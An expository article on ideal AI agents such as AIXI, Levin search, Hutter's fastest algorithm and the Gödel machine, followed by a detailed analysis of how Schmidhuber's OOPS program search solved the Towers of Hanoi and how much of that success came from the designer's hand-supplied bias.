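# What toy implementations of theoretically optimal agents have actually demonstrated

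## The three ideal agents and what is proved about them

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an ideal agent is a mathematically defined agent or problem solver with a proof that it is optimal in some stated sense. The proofs usually leave out the computation required or absorb it into a constant. Most attempts to turn such agents into working programs go back to three designs from around 2000. In 2000, Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an agent meant to learn and act well in any computable environment. Optimal program search, which looks for a program that solves a given problem, began with Leonid Levin in 1973, and Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber extended it in the early 2000s. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

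No computer can run AIXI as Hutter defined it, and the other designs are too slow to be practical on most problems. Since 2002, researchers have written programs that they describe as implementations or approximations of these ideals, and have tested them on puzzles, small games and, more recently, coding benchmarks. How much of an ideal agent's optimality carries over to such a program depends on exactly what the theorems prove.

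### Agents, environments and priors

Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a perception made up of an observation and a numerical reward. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of actions and perceptions. The agent's task is to collect as much total reward as it can over its lifetime. If the designer knows the environment and everything is finite, a program can find the best policy by checking every possible policy and keeping the one with the highest expected total reward.

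The environment is usually unknown in advance, so a Bayesian agent starts with a model class, the set of environments it treats as possible, and a prior, which gives each of them a weight. After each perception, the agent raises the weights of the environments that predicted it well and lowers the rest. Its forecast is the weighted average of all their forecasts, called a mixture.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff took this approach to its limit by treating every computer program as a hypothesis. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, and a universal Turing machine can run any program. For a given universal machine, Solomonoff's prior gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple hypotheses start with a large advantage.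 An object's Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

This prior guarantees a limit on total prediction error. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) gives the bound in a form that allows for actions. If a computable environment μ generates the perceptions, the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over every cycle of the agent's life, have an expected total of at most K(μ) ln 2. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 693 however long the agent lives, so the errors must shrink toward zero.

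No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern of zeros and ones, so no universal predictor is computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam first used in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, because this procedure computes it, but the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's predictor is only limit-computable: a program can produce estimates that converge on the right probability, but it can never determine how close they are. Getting an actual prediction means stopping the estimates somewhere, and Sterkenburg points out that any computable rule for stopping produces a predictor that is no longer universal. This holds for every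 program built on Solomonoff's prior, however fast the hardware.

The choice of reference machine is also unresolved. By the invariance theorem, switching to another universal machine changes an object's complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. This constant matters less as the data stream grows, but for a single sequence the two complexities can differ by any amount, depending on the two machines.

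### AIXI

AIXI joins Solomonoff's prior to decision theory. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. Let a stand for an action, e for a perception and r for the reward that the perception contains. In slightly condensed notation, the agent's choice in cycle k of a life of m cycles is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

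Here U is the reference machine, q is a program representing a possible environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The subscript 1:m means all cycles from the first to the last. The sum on the far right handles learning. It adds up the weights of all programs that, given the agent's actions, would have produced exactly the perceptions so far and would go on to produce the future under consideration. AIXI learns only by dropping programs that contradict the history from this sum. The alternating maxima and sums on the left handle planning. They take a maximum over each future action, because the agent can choose it, and a weighted sum over each future perception, because the agent can't. In effect, AIXI searches the tree of all possible futures to the end of its life and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

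A real computer can't carry out either half in full, for different reasons. Learning requires a sum over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no general procedure can tell which ones. Planning is computable given the predictions, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of cycles considered. With two possible actions and two possible perceptions per cycle, looking 20 cycles ahead means 4<sup>20</sup> branches, about a trillion.

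AIXI maximises expected reward under its own prior by construction. Hutter proved that its predictions converge on the truth for the actions it actually takes. He also proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. A variant of AIXI is self-optimizing, which means that in the long run it collects as much reward as an agent that knew the environment from the start, provided that some single policy can do this in every environment in the class.

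These results are weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving system, which would drive far better than AIXI because it starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads. AIXI's Pareto optimality only implies that Google's system would do worse than AIXI in some other environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments and that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

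A much stronger theorem is impossible for any agent, because no policy can come close in every environment to the performance of an optimal agent that knows which environment it is in. Hutter shows this with two simple environments. In each, the first action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0 in every later cycle, and the two environments differ only in which action leads to which reward. An agent that does not know which environment it is in will choose wrongly in one of them and can never recover. Convergence of AIXI's predictions does not solve this problem, because AIXI can remain wrong about actions it never tries.

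The definition also lets the designer choose the length of the planning horizon, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a long enough stretch of unpaid work earns an even longer paid holiday. An agent with a finite life works first and then takes the holiday. But if the horizon grows without limit, the agent always gains by working a little longer, so it never takes the holiday and earns nothing.

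AIXItl, Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the resulting reward. AIXItl admits a program only after finding a proof, below some maximum length, that the program never overestimates. In every cycle it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by these provable estimates, as any other program within the same limits that can be proved, within the length limit, never to overestimate. The theorem doesn't cover programs without such a proof, however well they act.

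AIXItl's computation time per cycle is of the order of t·2<sup>l</sup>. A length limit of 100 bits, roughly a dozen characters of text, allows about 10<sup>30</sup> programs. Before the first cycle, AIXItl also searches through all candidate proofs, which takes time exponential in their length and normally much longer than everything that follows. At best a direct implementation could handle toy environments, and in his 2012 overview Hutter still called AIXItl computationally intractable.

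### Levin search and bias-optimality

Levin search is for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a large number. It has no rewards and no environment to explore. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) gives the procedure as a short loop, in which P(q) is the prior probability of program q and T is a time limit that starts at one step.

1. Test every program q whose total time, including the time to check its output, is less than P(q)·T steps.
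2. If no program has solved the problem, double T and go back to the beginning.

Because the probabilities add up to at most one, a round takes no more than T steps. Suppose the only program that solves a problem has prior probability 2<sup>−20</sup> and needs 1,000 steps. It gets enough time in the first round where T exceeds 1,000 × 2<sup>20</sup>, which is the round with T = 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion. The earlier rounds together take about as many steps again. The search therefore takes on the order of 10<sup>9</sup> steps to find a 1,000-step program, or a few seconds on a machine that does a billion steps per second. If the program's prior probability were 2<sup>−60</sup>, the same machine would need more than 36,000 years.

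If some program p solves every instance of size k in f(k) steps, Levin search provably needs at most a constant times f(k) steps, where the constant is of the order of 1/P(p). The constant does not depend on the size of the instance, so the search's running time grows no faster than that of the best program. But the constant can be too large for the search to be practical. Schmidhuber remarks that constants above 2<sup>500</sup> make no sense within this universe, and presents OOPS, an extension of Levin search that reuses earlier solutions, as a way to reduce them.

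He also defines a kind of optimality that keeps the constants in view. A searcher is n-bias-optimal if, for any total search time T<sub>max</sub>, it is guaranteed to solve every problem r that has a solution p with

$$t(p,r)\;\le\;\frac{P(p\mid r)\,T_{max}}{n}$$

where t(p,r) is the time it takes to create and test p on r. With n = 1 the searcher is bias-optimal: no candidate program takes up more than its prior probability's share of the total time. Levin search comes close, since it loses only about half its time to the repeated rounds.

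The "bias" in the name is the prior, and the definition allows any prior. If the designer of the search in the example adds a few well-chosen instructions to the programming language, raising the solution's prior probability from 2<sup>−20</sup> to 2<sup>−5</sup>, the search time drops from about a billion steps to about 33,000. Both searches are equally close to bias-optimal, so the entire 32,768-fold speedup comes from the designer's choice of instructions. For very small searches, the theorem is almost trivial. Schmidhuber mentions a planner that splits its time equally between breadth-first and depth-first search, and so takes at most about twice as long as the better of the two. A report that a bias-optimal search solved a hard puzzle is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the solution's prior probability.

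### Hutter's fastest algorithm for all well-defined problems

Levin search multiplies the running time of the best program by a large constant, and it requires a fast way to check answers. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed both restrictions at the cost of a large additive constant. His algorithm starts from a program p\* that is correct but possibly very slow, or from a formal specification of the problem. It then runs three processes in parallel:

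- One process, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all proofs in a formal logical system. It looks for proofs that some program p computes the same function as p\* and that p never takes longer than a stated time bound t<sub>p</sub>.
- Another, also with 10%, computes the values of these time bounds for the input x at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program that currently has the best bound, in bursts that double in length.

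Hutter proved that for every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

$$c_p\;+\;5\,t_p(x)\;+\;d_p\,b_p(x)$$

where b<sub>p</sub>(x) is the time it takes to work out the bound t<sub>p</sub>(x) itself, which is often negligible. The constants d<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>p</sub> depend on p but not on the input. Nobody has to know p beforehand. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices. If there is an undiscovered method that provably takes time proportional to n² log n, his algorithm already multiplies matrices at most five times slower than that method, apart from an additive constant.

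The problem is the size of that constant, which is about 40·2<sup>L+1</sup> times a factor of order L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. A 1,000-bit proof would fit into two lines of text, but its constant is above 10<sup>302</sup> steps even without the L² factor. For any input that will ever occur, the algorithm spends almost all its running time looking for the proof. Hutter acknowledged this and offered the result partly as a warning against growth-rate notation that hides such large constants.

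The theorem also depends on the provability condition. By Blum's speed-up theorem, some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by ignoring every program that lacks a proof. As a result, it cannot benefit from a fast program whose correctness has no short proof. The theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems either, because there is nothing exact to prove.

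### The Gödel machine

The proof searcher in Hutter's algorithm is fixed, so it adds the same enormous overhead to every new problem. Schmidhuber proposed making the proof searcher part of the code that the machine may rewrite. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005) describes a machine that starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard reinforcement learning method, and runs a proof searcher alongside it. While the solver interacts with the environment, the proof searcher looks for a new piece of code, called switchprog, and a proof that switching to it would be beneficial.

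The proofs start from axioms that the designer writes into the machine. There are six kinds:

- how the hardware's state changes from one step to the next
- which rewards and costs follow from which events
- what the designer knows about the environment
- ordinary mathematics, including probability theory
- the initial contents of the memory, including the machine's own program
- the utility function u, which the machine is to maximise

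Putting a full description of a program inside that same program sounds circular but is possible, just as a program can print its own source code. The proof searcher can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference, record a part of the memory that it has just read as a fact, or set a new switchprog. It has no instruction that could insert a false step. After each addition it can check whether the last line is a target theorem, which has the form

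$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)]\;>\;u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)]$$

In this formula, s is the state of the machine and Env is the state of the environment at time t<sub>1</sub>. A switchbit of 1 means running switchprog now, and a switchbit of 0 means continuing with the present code. Once the machine has proved such an inequality, it runs switchprog, and the new code may replace any of the old code, including the proof searcher. The machine does not have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the few steps the change takes.

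By the global optimality theorem, running the current switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative, provided that u can be written down formally and the axioms are consistent. The proof is short. Keeping the present code includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of every better rewrite the machine might find later. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false and the machine could not have proved it. This last step requires slightly more than consistency, because consistent axioms can still include a false statement about the environment, from which the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

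The theorem covers only the rewrites that the machine makes. It does not guarantee that a useful rewrite exists, that its usefulness can be proved, or that the machine will find the proof within its lifetime. A Gödel machine that never proves anything runs its initial solver until it stops, and still satisfies the theorem. A separate result bounds the time needed to find a proof. The proof searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, on the same kind of schedule as Levin search, so it finds a proof in at most 1/P(w) times the number of steps that the best technique w would need. The constant 1/P(w) has the same consequences as before. The machine might later rewrite its searcher to reduce this constant, but it has to find the proof for that improvement with the original, slower searcher.

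Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, acknowledges the limits of the design. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so even a machine with unlimited resources must pass over some good rewrites. A machine with limited resources must also pass over those it cannot prove useful in the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber answers that humans cannot do much without a proof either. That is doubtful for software, since programmers routinely adopt changes because they do better in tests. Schmidhuber's 2005 paper ends by leaving open the practical question of which useful theorems a designer should supply as extra axioms, so that the machine does not have to prove them from scratch.

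### Running, approximating and being inspired by an ideal

Running an ideal means executing its definition, so that the theorem applies to the program with all its constants included. Levin search can be run this way because it is an ordinary algorithm that will finish on a small enough problem. Hutter's fastest algorithm and the Gödel machine are also computable, and the only obstacle to running them is the amount of computation they need. AIXI's definition cannot be run on any computer.

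An approximation replaces some part of the definition with something cheaper, and the question is then which theorems survive the exchange. The prediction guarantee behind AIXI survives in a reduced form. Veness and colleagues prove that for any countable model class the mixture's total expected squared error is at most

$$\min_{\rho}\,\{-\ln w_\rho + D(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\}$$

where w<sub>ρ</sub> is the prior weight of model ρ and D measures how far ρ is from the true environment μ. If the class contains a good model with a reasonable weight, the agent will predict well. If it does not, the bound is worthless. The assurance that a good model is in the class came from including every program, and that is precisely the part of AIXI that an approximation has to give up.

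In a similar case from program search, Schmidhuber and two colleagues ran a version of Levin search in the 1990s that raised the probability of programs that had solved earlier tasks. Each search was still bias-optimal for the adjusted prior. But the adjustments followed a rule of thumb, and Schmidhuber later conceded that they could slow the search on subsequent tasks.

A program inspired by an ideal uses one of its ideas, such as a preference for simple models or the ability to edit its own code, but the theorem about the ideal doesn't apply to it. The program may well perform better than a faithful approximation, but the evidence for it has to come from its own results. Authors do not always distinguish between approximation and inspiration. On the first page of their paper, Veness and colleagues describe their method as based on a "direct approximation" of AIXI and their agent as "directly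 inspired" by the theory.

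## A program search that learned the Towers of Hanoi, 2002–2004

Small experiments with Levin search came before OOPS. In the mid-1990s Schmidhuber used a probabilistic variant to look for simple neural networks. The search tried short programs, written in a language of 13 instructions, that set a network's 100 weights. It checked each program against only three training examples. One task was to count how many inputs were switched on, which requires every weight to be 1. A four-number program that writes a 1 and jumps back to the start solves it. Piepenbrock and Brugman repeated the experiments with a systematic search in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020). On a harder task, where each weight had to equal its position, they found a solution after 16,733 programs. When they swapped two of the 13 instructions for slightly different ones, the same task took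 69,349 programs.

In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997), Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering ran Levin search on a maze with 952 free squares. The agent could sense only whether the way was open ahead, to the left or to the right. After about 97 million steps, the search found a program that follows a shortest path of 127 steps by repeating one routine six times, which is to go to the fifth opening on the left and turn left. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, did not solve the maze within a billion steps when it had similarly limited information, though it also had no jump instruction and so could not form loops. The winning program has only four instructions because the designers had supplied commands such as "step forward until the left field is free, then rotate left".

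The adaptive version of Levin search, which favours instructions from earlier successful programs, goes back to *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA* (Wiering and Schmidhuber, 1996). In a second maze, plain Levin search took 27.8 million steps to find seven goals. After practice on smaller sets of goals, the adaptive version took 289,000 steps, or 230,000 with a procedure for undoing adjustments that had not helped. After the fifth goal, however, the adjustments favoured that goal's solution so strongly that they slowed the search for the sixth. Schmidhuber designed OOPS to reuse earlier solutions without this risk.

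### How OOPS works

OOPS takes a series of tasks in a fixed order. Each time it solves one, it freezes the successful program, which means storing it where later programs can call it or copy it but can't change it. To find a single program that solves the first n tasks, OOPS then does the following:

1. Set a time limit T of two steps.
2. Spend up to half of T on the most recent successful program and its extensions, testing them only on task n.
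3. Spend up to half of T on fresh programs, testing them on all tasks from 1 to n.
4. If neither search has succeeded, double T and go back to step 2. Otherwise freeze the new code and move on to the next task.

Both halves are Levin searches. OOPS can safely test extensions on only the newest task because of how it builds programs. It adds one instruction, or token, at a time and runs each partial program, or prefix, as it goes. It adds a new token only when the running program reaches the end of its code and needs another. The frozen program finished the earlier tasks without needing more, so anything OOPS appends will never run on those tasks. An extension that solves task n therefore still solves all the earlier ones.

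A prefix can also change how the search continues. Each task has its own working memory, which includes a table of the current probability of each instruction. A running prefix can edit this table and so determine which continuations get the most time. Schmidhuber calls this metasearching, since the search covers ways of searching as well as solutions. His language includes an instruction, boostq, that goes through a frozen program and raises the probability of every instruction in it. Changes to the table apply only to continuations of the prefix that made them, so a bad change wastes only the time allotted to that prefix. Adaptive Levin search, by contrast, carried its changes over to every later task.

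Prefixes can overwrite memory, so OOPS has to undo their changes. It explores the tree of prefixes depth first and saves the old value of each memory cell before changing it. When a prefix causes an error or runs out of time, OOPS restores the saved values and tries the next token. A prefix runs out of time when its total running time on all the tasks on which OOPS is testing it exceeds its probability times the time limit. If there are 73 equally likely instructions and T has reached 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion steps, a fresh prefix of two tokens may run for about 100,000 steps, and one of three tokens for about 1,400.

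Schmidhuber proved that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal for the current task. If some program p solves it in k steps and has probability P(p), given the code frozen so far, OOPS finds a solution within

$$\frac{8\,k}{P(p)}$$

steps. The 8 is the product of three losses of at most a factor of 2 each: dividing the time between extensions and fresh programs, repeating work each time T doubles, and restoring memory. This leaves out hardware overhead such as measuring time and switching between tasks. With that included, Schmidhuber expected a slowdown of less than 100.

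Frozen programs can greatly speed up the search if they increase P(p), and they never lower the probability of a program that already worked without them. But the theorem does not cover the choice of tasks. OOPS can't generate easier tasks to practice on, and Schmidhuber warns that a badly chosen series can take longer than the final task alone. The method also needs an environment it can reset exactly, such as a simulation. This may not be possible with a physical robot.

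### The language and the tasks

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, n disks of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves: 7 for 3 disks and 1,073,741,823 for 30. A recursive procedure, meaning one that calls itself, can produce all of these solutions in a few lines of code. To move n disks, it calls itself to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then calls itself again to move the n − 1 disks on top of it.

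Schmidhuber wrote a programming language for the experiment, modelled on Forth, in which instructions take their inputs from a stack of numbers and put their results back on it. It had 73 instructions:

- 61 general ones for arithmetic, comparisons, handling the stack, defining and calling functions, and changing probabilities
- 7 short programs that Schmidhuber had composed by hand from the general instructions
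- 5 for the tasks themselves, three of them for Hanoi

One of the Hanoi instructions moves a disk from the source peg to the destination peg. The other two each swap the labels of two pegs. An illegal move stops the program.

All 73 instructions started out equally likely. For Hanoi, Schmidhuber then raised the probabilities of six by hand. Three of these put the numbers 3, 4 and 5 on the stack, which are the code numbers of the three Hanoi instructions. The other three were doubling, subtracting one, and boostq. Each of the six went from 1.4% to 14.5%, and each of the remaining 67 fell to 0.2%.

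Even so, OOPS did not get past 3 disks in a week on an ordinary 1.5 GHz computer. Schmidhuber therefore put 30 easier tasks first, to teach the system "something about recursion". In these tasks, a program receives a number n and has to write n ones followed by n twos (1<sup>n</sup>2<sup>n</sup>). They required two more instructions, one to write a 1 and one to write a 2, which brought the total from 71 to 73. The n-th task was to handle every case up to n, and the 30 Hanoi tasks were set up the same way.

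### What OOPS found

The whole run took about four days.

| Task | Time since the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1<sup>n</sup>2<sup>n</sup>, n = 1 | under a second | a two-token program |
| n = 2 to 5 | under an hour | extensions of that program, up to 26 tokens |
| n = 6 | 0.3 days | a fresh five-token program that works for every n |
| n = 7 to 30 | 20 milliseconds later | the same program |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | under a millisecond later | the instruction that moves a disk |
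| 2 disks | more than a day | a fresh eight-token program |
| 3 disks | about 3 days | a fresh ten-token program that works for any number of disks |
| 4 to 30 disks | about 4 days | the same program |

OOPS solved the first five tasks by repeatedly patching its first program, which became long and solved only those five cases. On the sixth task, the search through fresh programs found a solution first, with *defnp c1 calltp c2 endnp*. This builds a procedure that stops if n is 0 and otherwise subtracts one from n, writes a 1, calls itself, and writes a 2. Schmidhuber notes that the search for this program did not benefit from the solutions to the first five tasks.

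The Hanoi solver is *c3 dec boostq defnp c4 calltp c3 c5 calltp endnp*. Its first three tokens put a 3 on the stack, subtract one, and boost every instruction in frozen program number 2, which is the recursive 1<sup>n</sup>2<sup>n</sup> solver. The other seven build and run the Hanoi procedure. The procedure stops if no disks are left. Otherwise it reduces the number of disks, n, by one, swaps two peg labels, calls itself, moves a disk, swaps two labels again, and calls itself again.

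Only 9 of the 60 tasks required new code. OOPS solved the other 51 by running a program it had already frozen. The last 27 Hanoi tasks still added about a day because executing the moves takes time. The 30-disk puzzle alone used 33 billion steps. In total, OOPS tested 93,994,568,009 prefixes, which ran for fewer than four instructions on average, and used about 679 billion steps.

### What the probabilities measure

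The search time is roughly proportional to 1/P(p), so the probability of the Hanoi solver shows how much each ingredient contributed. Schmidhuber worked out four of the five cases below. The fifth, with the earlier solution but no hand boosts, follows from the same formula. The last column gives the probability in bits, and each extra bit doubles the search time.

| What the search starts with | Tokens | Probability | Bits |
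|---|---|---|---|
| 73 equally likely instructions | 7 | 9 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 43 |
| Hand boosts | 7 | 4.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 44 |
| Earlier solution, no hand boosts | 9 | 1.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 49 |
| Hand boosts and earlier solution | 10 | 9.3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 33 |
| Only the needed instructions | 7 | 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 20 |

The actual run corresponds to 9.3 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. With six boosted instructions, a boosted token has a probability of 74/511, so the three-token prefix has a probability of (74/511)<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.003. The prefix then boosts five more instructions, which lowers the probability of each boosted token to 74/876. All seven remaining tokens are now boosted, so the total is

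$$\left(\tfrac{74}{511}\right)^3\left(\tfrac{74}{876}\right)^7\approx 9.3\times10^{-11}$$

Without the earlier solution, four of the seven essential tokens (*defnp*, *endnp* and both uses of *calltp*) would have had a probability of 1/511 each, giving the seven tokens a combined probability of 4.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. The ten-token program is about 2,000 times as probable as this, and about 1,000 times as probable as the seven tokens with no boosts. Schmidhuber puts the speedup at "a factor of 1000 or so" and estimates that the search would otherwise have taken several years.

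This is real learning from one task to another, because nobody told the system to begin its Hanoi program by boosting the instructions of an earlier solution. But it depended on boosts Schmidhuber had made by hand. On their own, these did slightly more harm than good, since they made *defnp*, *calltp* and *endnp* less likely. They helped by making a prefix that uses *boostq* more likely, and by keeping the numbers 3, 4 and 5 likely afterwards. Without the hand boosts, the best prefix of this kind is *c2 boostq*, and the complete program has a probability of about 1.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. That is 50 times less likely than writing the seven Hanoi tokens directly, so the earlier solution would not have helped in this way.

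The choice of training task mattered too. In this language, the solvers for 1<sup>n</sup>2<sup>n</sup> and Hanoi share the same basic structure, although Schmidhuber describes the tasks as "seemingly unrelated". The four tokens that the earlier solution made more likely are the ones that form this structure. Schmidhuber picked the training task to teach recursion after a week of searching without it had failed, and he wrote that to illustrate the method "we need an example where it does profit". He did not report a run with a different training task, so the experiment doesn't show how often such transfer would occur when the designer does not know the solution.

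If the designer removes every instruction that the Hanoi procedure does not need, the solver's probability rises to (1/7)<sup>7</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, by Schmidhuber's calculation. But the procedure uses only six different instructions, because *calltp* occurs twice, so the figure should be (1/6)<sup>7</sup>, or 3.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. Either way, the solver becomes more than ten million times as probable as with 73 equally likely instructions, whereas learning and hand boosts together had gained a factor of about 1,000. According to Schmidhuber, OOPS with this reduced instruction set could solve the 10-disk puzzle within an hour with no training on easier tasks, although the language would no longer be universal.

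None of these figures includes the most important help, the instructions *defnp*, *calltp* and *endnp* themselves. They are among the seven programs that Schmidhuber composed by hand, and he introduces them as useful for procedures that "call themselves on decreasing problem sizes". *Defnp* starts a procedure that returns if its top input is 0 and otherwise subtracts one from it. *Calltp* makes the procedure call itself on a copy of its inputs, and *endnp* closes the definition and runs it. Schmidhuber had therefore already supplied the general form of a recursion that counts down to zero, and OOPS had to find what to put inside it.

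The seven-token Hanoi procedure has 39 tokens when written in general instructions. Shorter versions may well exist, but even a 15-token program would have a probability of about 10<sup>−28</sup> with equal weights, and the search for it would take more than a hundred trillion years at two million steps per second. In that case, the three hand-written instructions reduced the search by about 50 bits, compared with about 10 bits for the earlier solution and the boosts.

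A recent theorem supports this kind of accounting. In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) studied searches, including Levin search, whose only information about a candidate program is its score. He proved that, under certain conditions, each bit of structure built into such a search removes at most one bit of the remaining search. The theorem is about finding programs that generate a given sequence, and its conditions include a single shortest solution and a score that registers only exact success, so it does not strictly cover the Hanoi run. But OOPS also got no credit for partial solutions, and almost everything that shortened its search can be traced to a particular decision by the designer.

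The 8-bias-optimality of OOPS explains little of the outcome, because the theorem held both during the week when the program was stuck at 3 disks and during the successful run, while P(p) changed between the two.

### The comparison with planners and reinforcement learners

Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, a shorter conference paper on the same experiment, presents OOPS as the first general system to learn a solver for any number of disks. It compares OOPS with earlier approaches. Charles Anderson's 1986 reinforcement learner solved the puzzle with up to 3 disks, and Pat Langley's 1985 learning system, based on if-then rules, solved it with up to 5. AI planners, which search systematically through possible moves, tended to fail beyond 15, according to a personal communication from the planning researcher Jana Koehler.

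A planner has to produce every move, which means 32,767 moves for 15 disks and more than a billion for 30. OOPS had to find ten tokens, and the resulting program then produced the moves. The comparison is good evidence that when a long solution follows a simple rule, searching for the rule can be much easier. It provides little evidence about whether OOPS divides its time well among programs, since the planners and reinforcement learners were not searching for programs.

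One could test that by giving the same 73 instructions to another program search, either a simple one that generates programs at random or a stronger one such as genetic programming, which mutates and recombines programs. Schmidhuber reported no such test. He did argue that most genetic programming systems of the time could not handle loops or recursion, which would have ruled them out for this puzzle. But that is also a difference in the language, not in how the search allocates time.

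The failed week-long run without the easier tasks is the closest thing to a control. In that run, OOPS got as far as Anderson's reinforcement learner but not as far as Langley's system or the planners. Searching for programs had no advantage until OOPS found the recursive program, which raised the limit from 3 disks to 30 at once.

Schmidhuber also points out that OOPS had to search through more than 70 instructions, most of them unnecessary, while planners get only the moves they need. This is a fair point about the size of the search, but the planners had nothing like *defnp* and did not have to find a method that works for all sizes. A planner that could define recursive procedures would be a much closer comparison.

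Another of his comparisons depends heavily on the choice of puzzle. The search and all the runs together took 20 times as long as the finished program needs for the 30-disk puzzle, and he calls the method "really quick in a quite pragmatic sense". The ratio is low because the 30-disk solution is so long. Removing a disk halves the running time, so the program needs about 30,000 steps for 10 disks, and the search that found it took some 17 million times as long.

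### What Schmidhuber conceded

Schmidhuber was open about the prior knowledge in his set-up. In the 2002 preprint he promised to identify "several more or less hidden sources of initial bias", and he goes through them there and in the 2004 article. Besides the boosts, he notes that he gave the task-specific instructions the lowest code numbers because small numbers are the easiest for a program to compute. He also put the number of disks and a symbol for each peg on the stack at the start. He describes this as "substantial, nontrivial prior knowledge" that symbols for the pegs are useful and that it helps to know the size of the problem. He says less about the recursion instructions, which he defines in the appendix but does not count when he analyses the speedup.

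He proposed measuring prior knowledge by search time, defining the degree of bias as 1 divided by the time an optimal searcher needs. By this measure, the failed week meant that the bias toward Hanoi was "still too weak". He wrote that the experiment was meant to illustrate how the method works, not to find the best initial bias. It succeeded as an illustration, because OOPS ran as defined, froze and reused its solutions, and rewrote its own search probabilities in a way that helped the search.

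He was more optimistic about scaling. In the preprint, he wrote that OOPS should scale to large problems in "an essentially unbeatable fashion", which he changed to "in bias-optimal fashion" in the journal article. In both versions, he expected computers to become a billion times faster over the next 30 years. OOPS could then learn to solve the 20-disk puzzle from scratch in about a day, without boosts for the task-specific instructions or training on easier tasks first. The recursion instructions would still be part of the language.

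Both versions also estimate the physical limits of such a search. A computer with the mass of the sun, running as fast as physics allows, might take a minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10<sup>20</sup> steps. Additional 300-bit programs would remain out of reach for centuries. With 73 equally likely instructions, a 200-bit program has about 32 tokens and a 300-bit program about 48.

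## What became of OOPS, 2004–2026

When Schmidhuber published OOPS, he expected universal search to become practical. In December 2002 he and Hutter held a NIPS workshop, *Universal Learning Algorithms and Optimal Search*, and announced a "renaissance" in the field. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described the new methods as "theoretically optimal and practically feasible". But few researchers adopted OOPS, and most of the later systems borrowed its ideas without running it.

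### How the claims changed

In the abstract of the 2002 preprint, Schmidhuber called OOPS "the fastest general way of solving one task after another", at least "in a quite pragmatic sense". In that year's conference paper, he called it "an optimally fast way" of solving each task. In the 2004 journal article, he claimed only that the method was "in a certain sense time-optimal". He had promised in the preprint's abstract that OOPS would scale in "essentially unbeatable fashion", but in the article he changed this to "near-optimal in a certain sense". He also added a warning that bias-optimality is "a particular restricted notion of optimality" and may not suit every situation.

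The theorem did not change, and it compares OOPS only with searches that use the same prior. A method that uses other information, such as credit for partial solutions, could be much faster, so the later wording is the accurate one.

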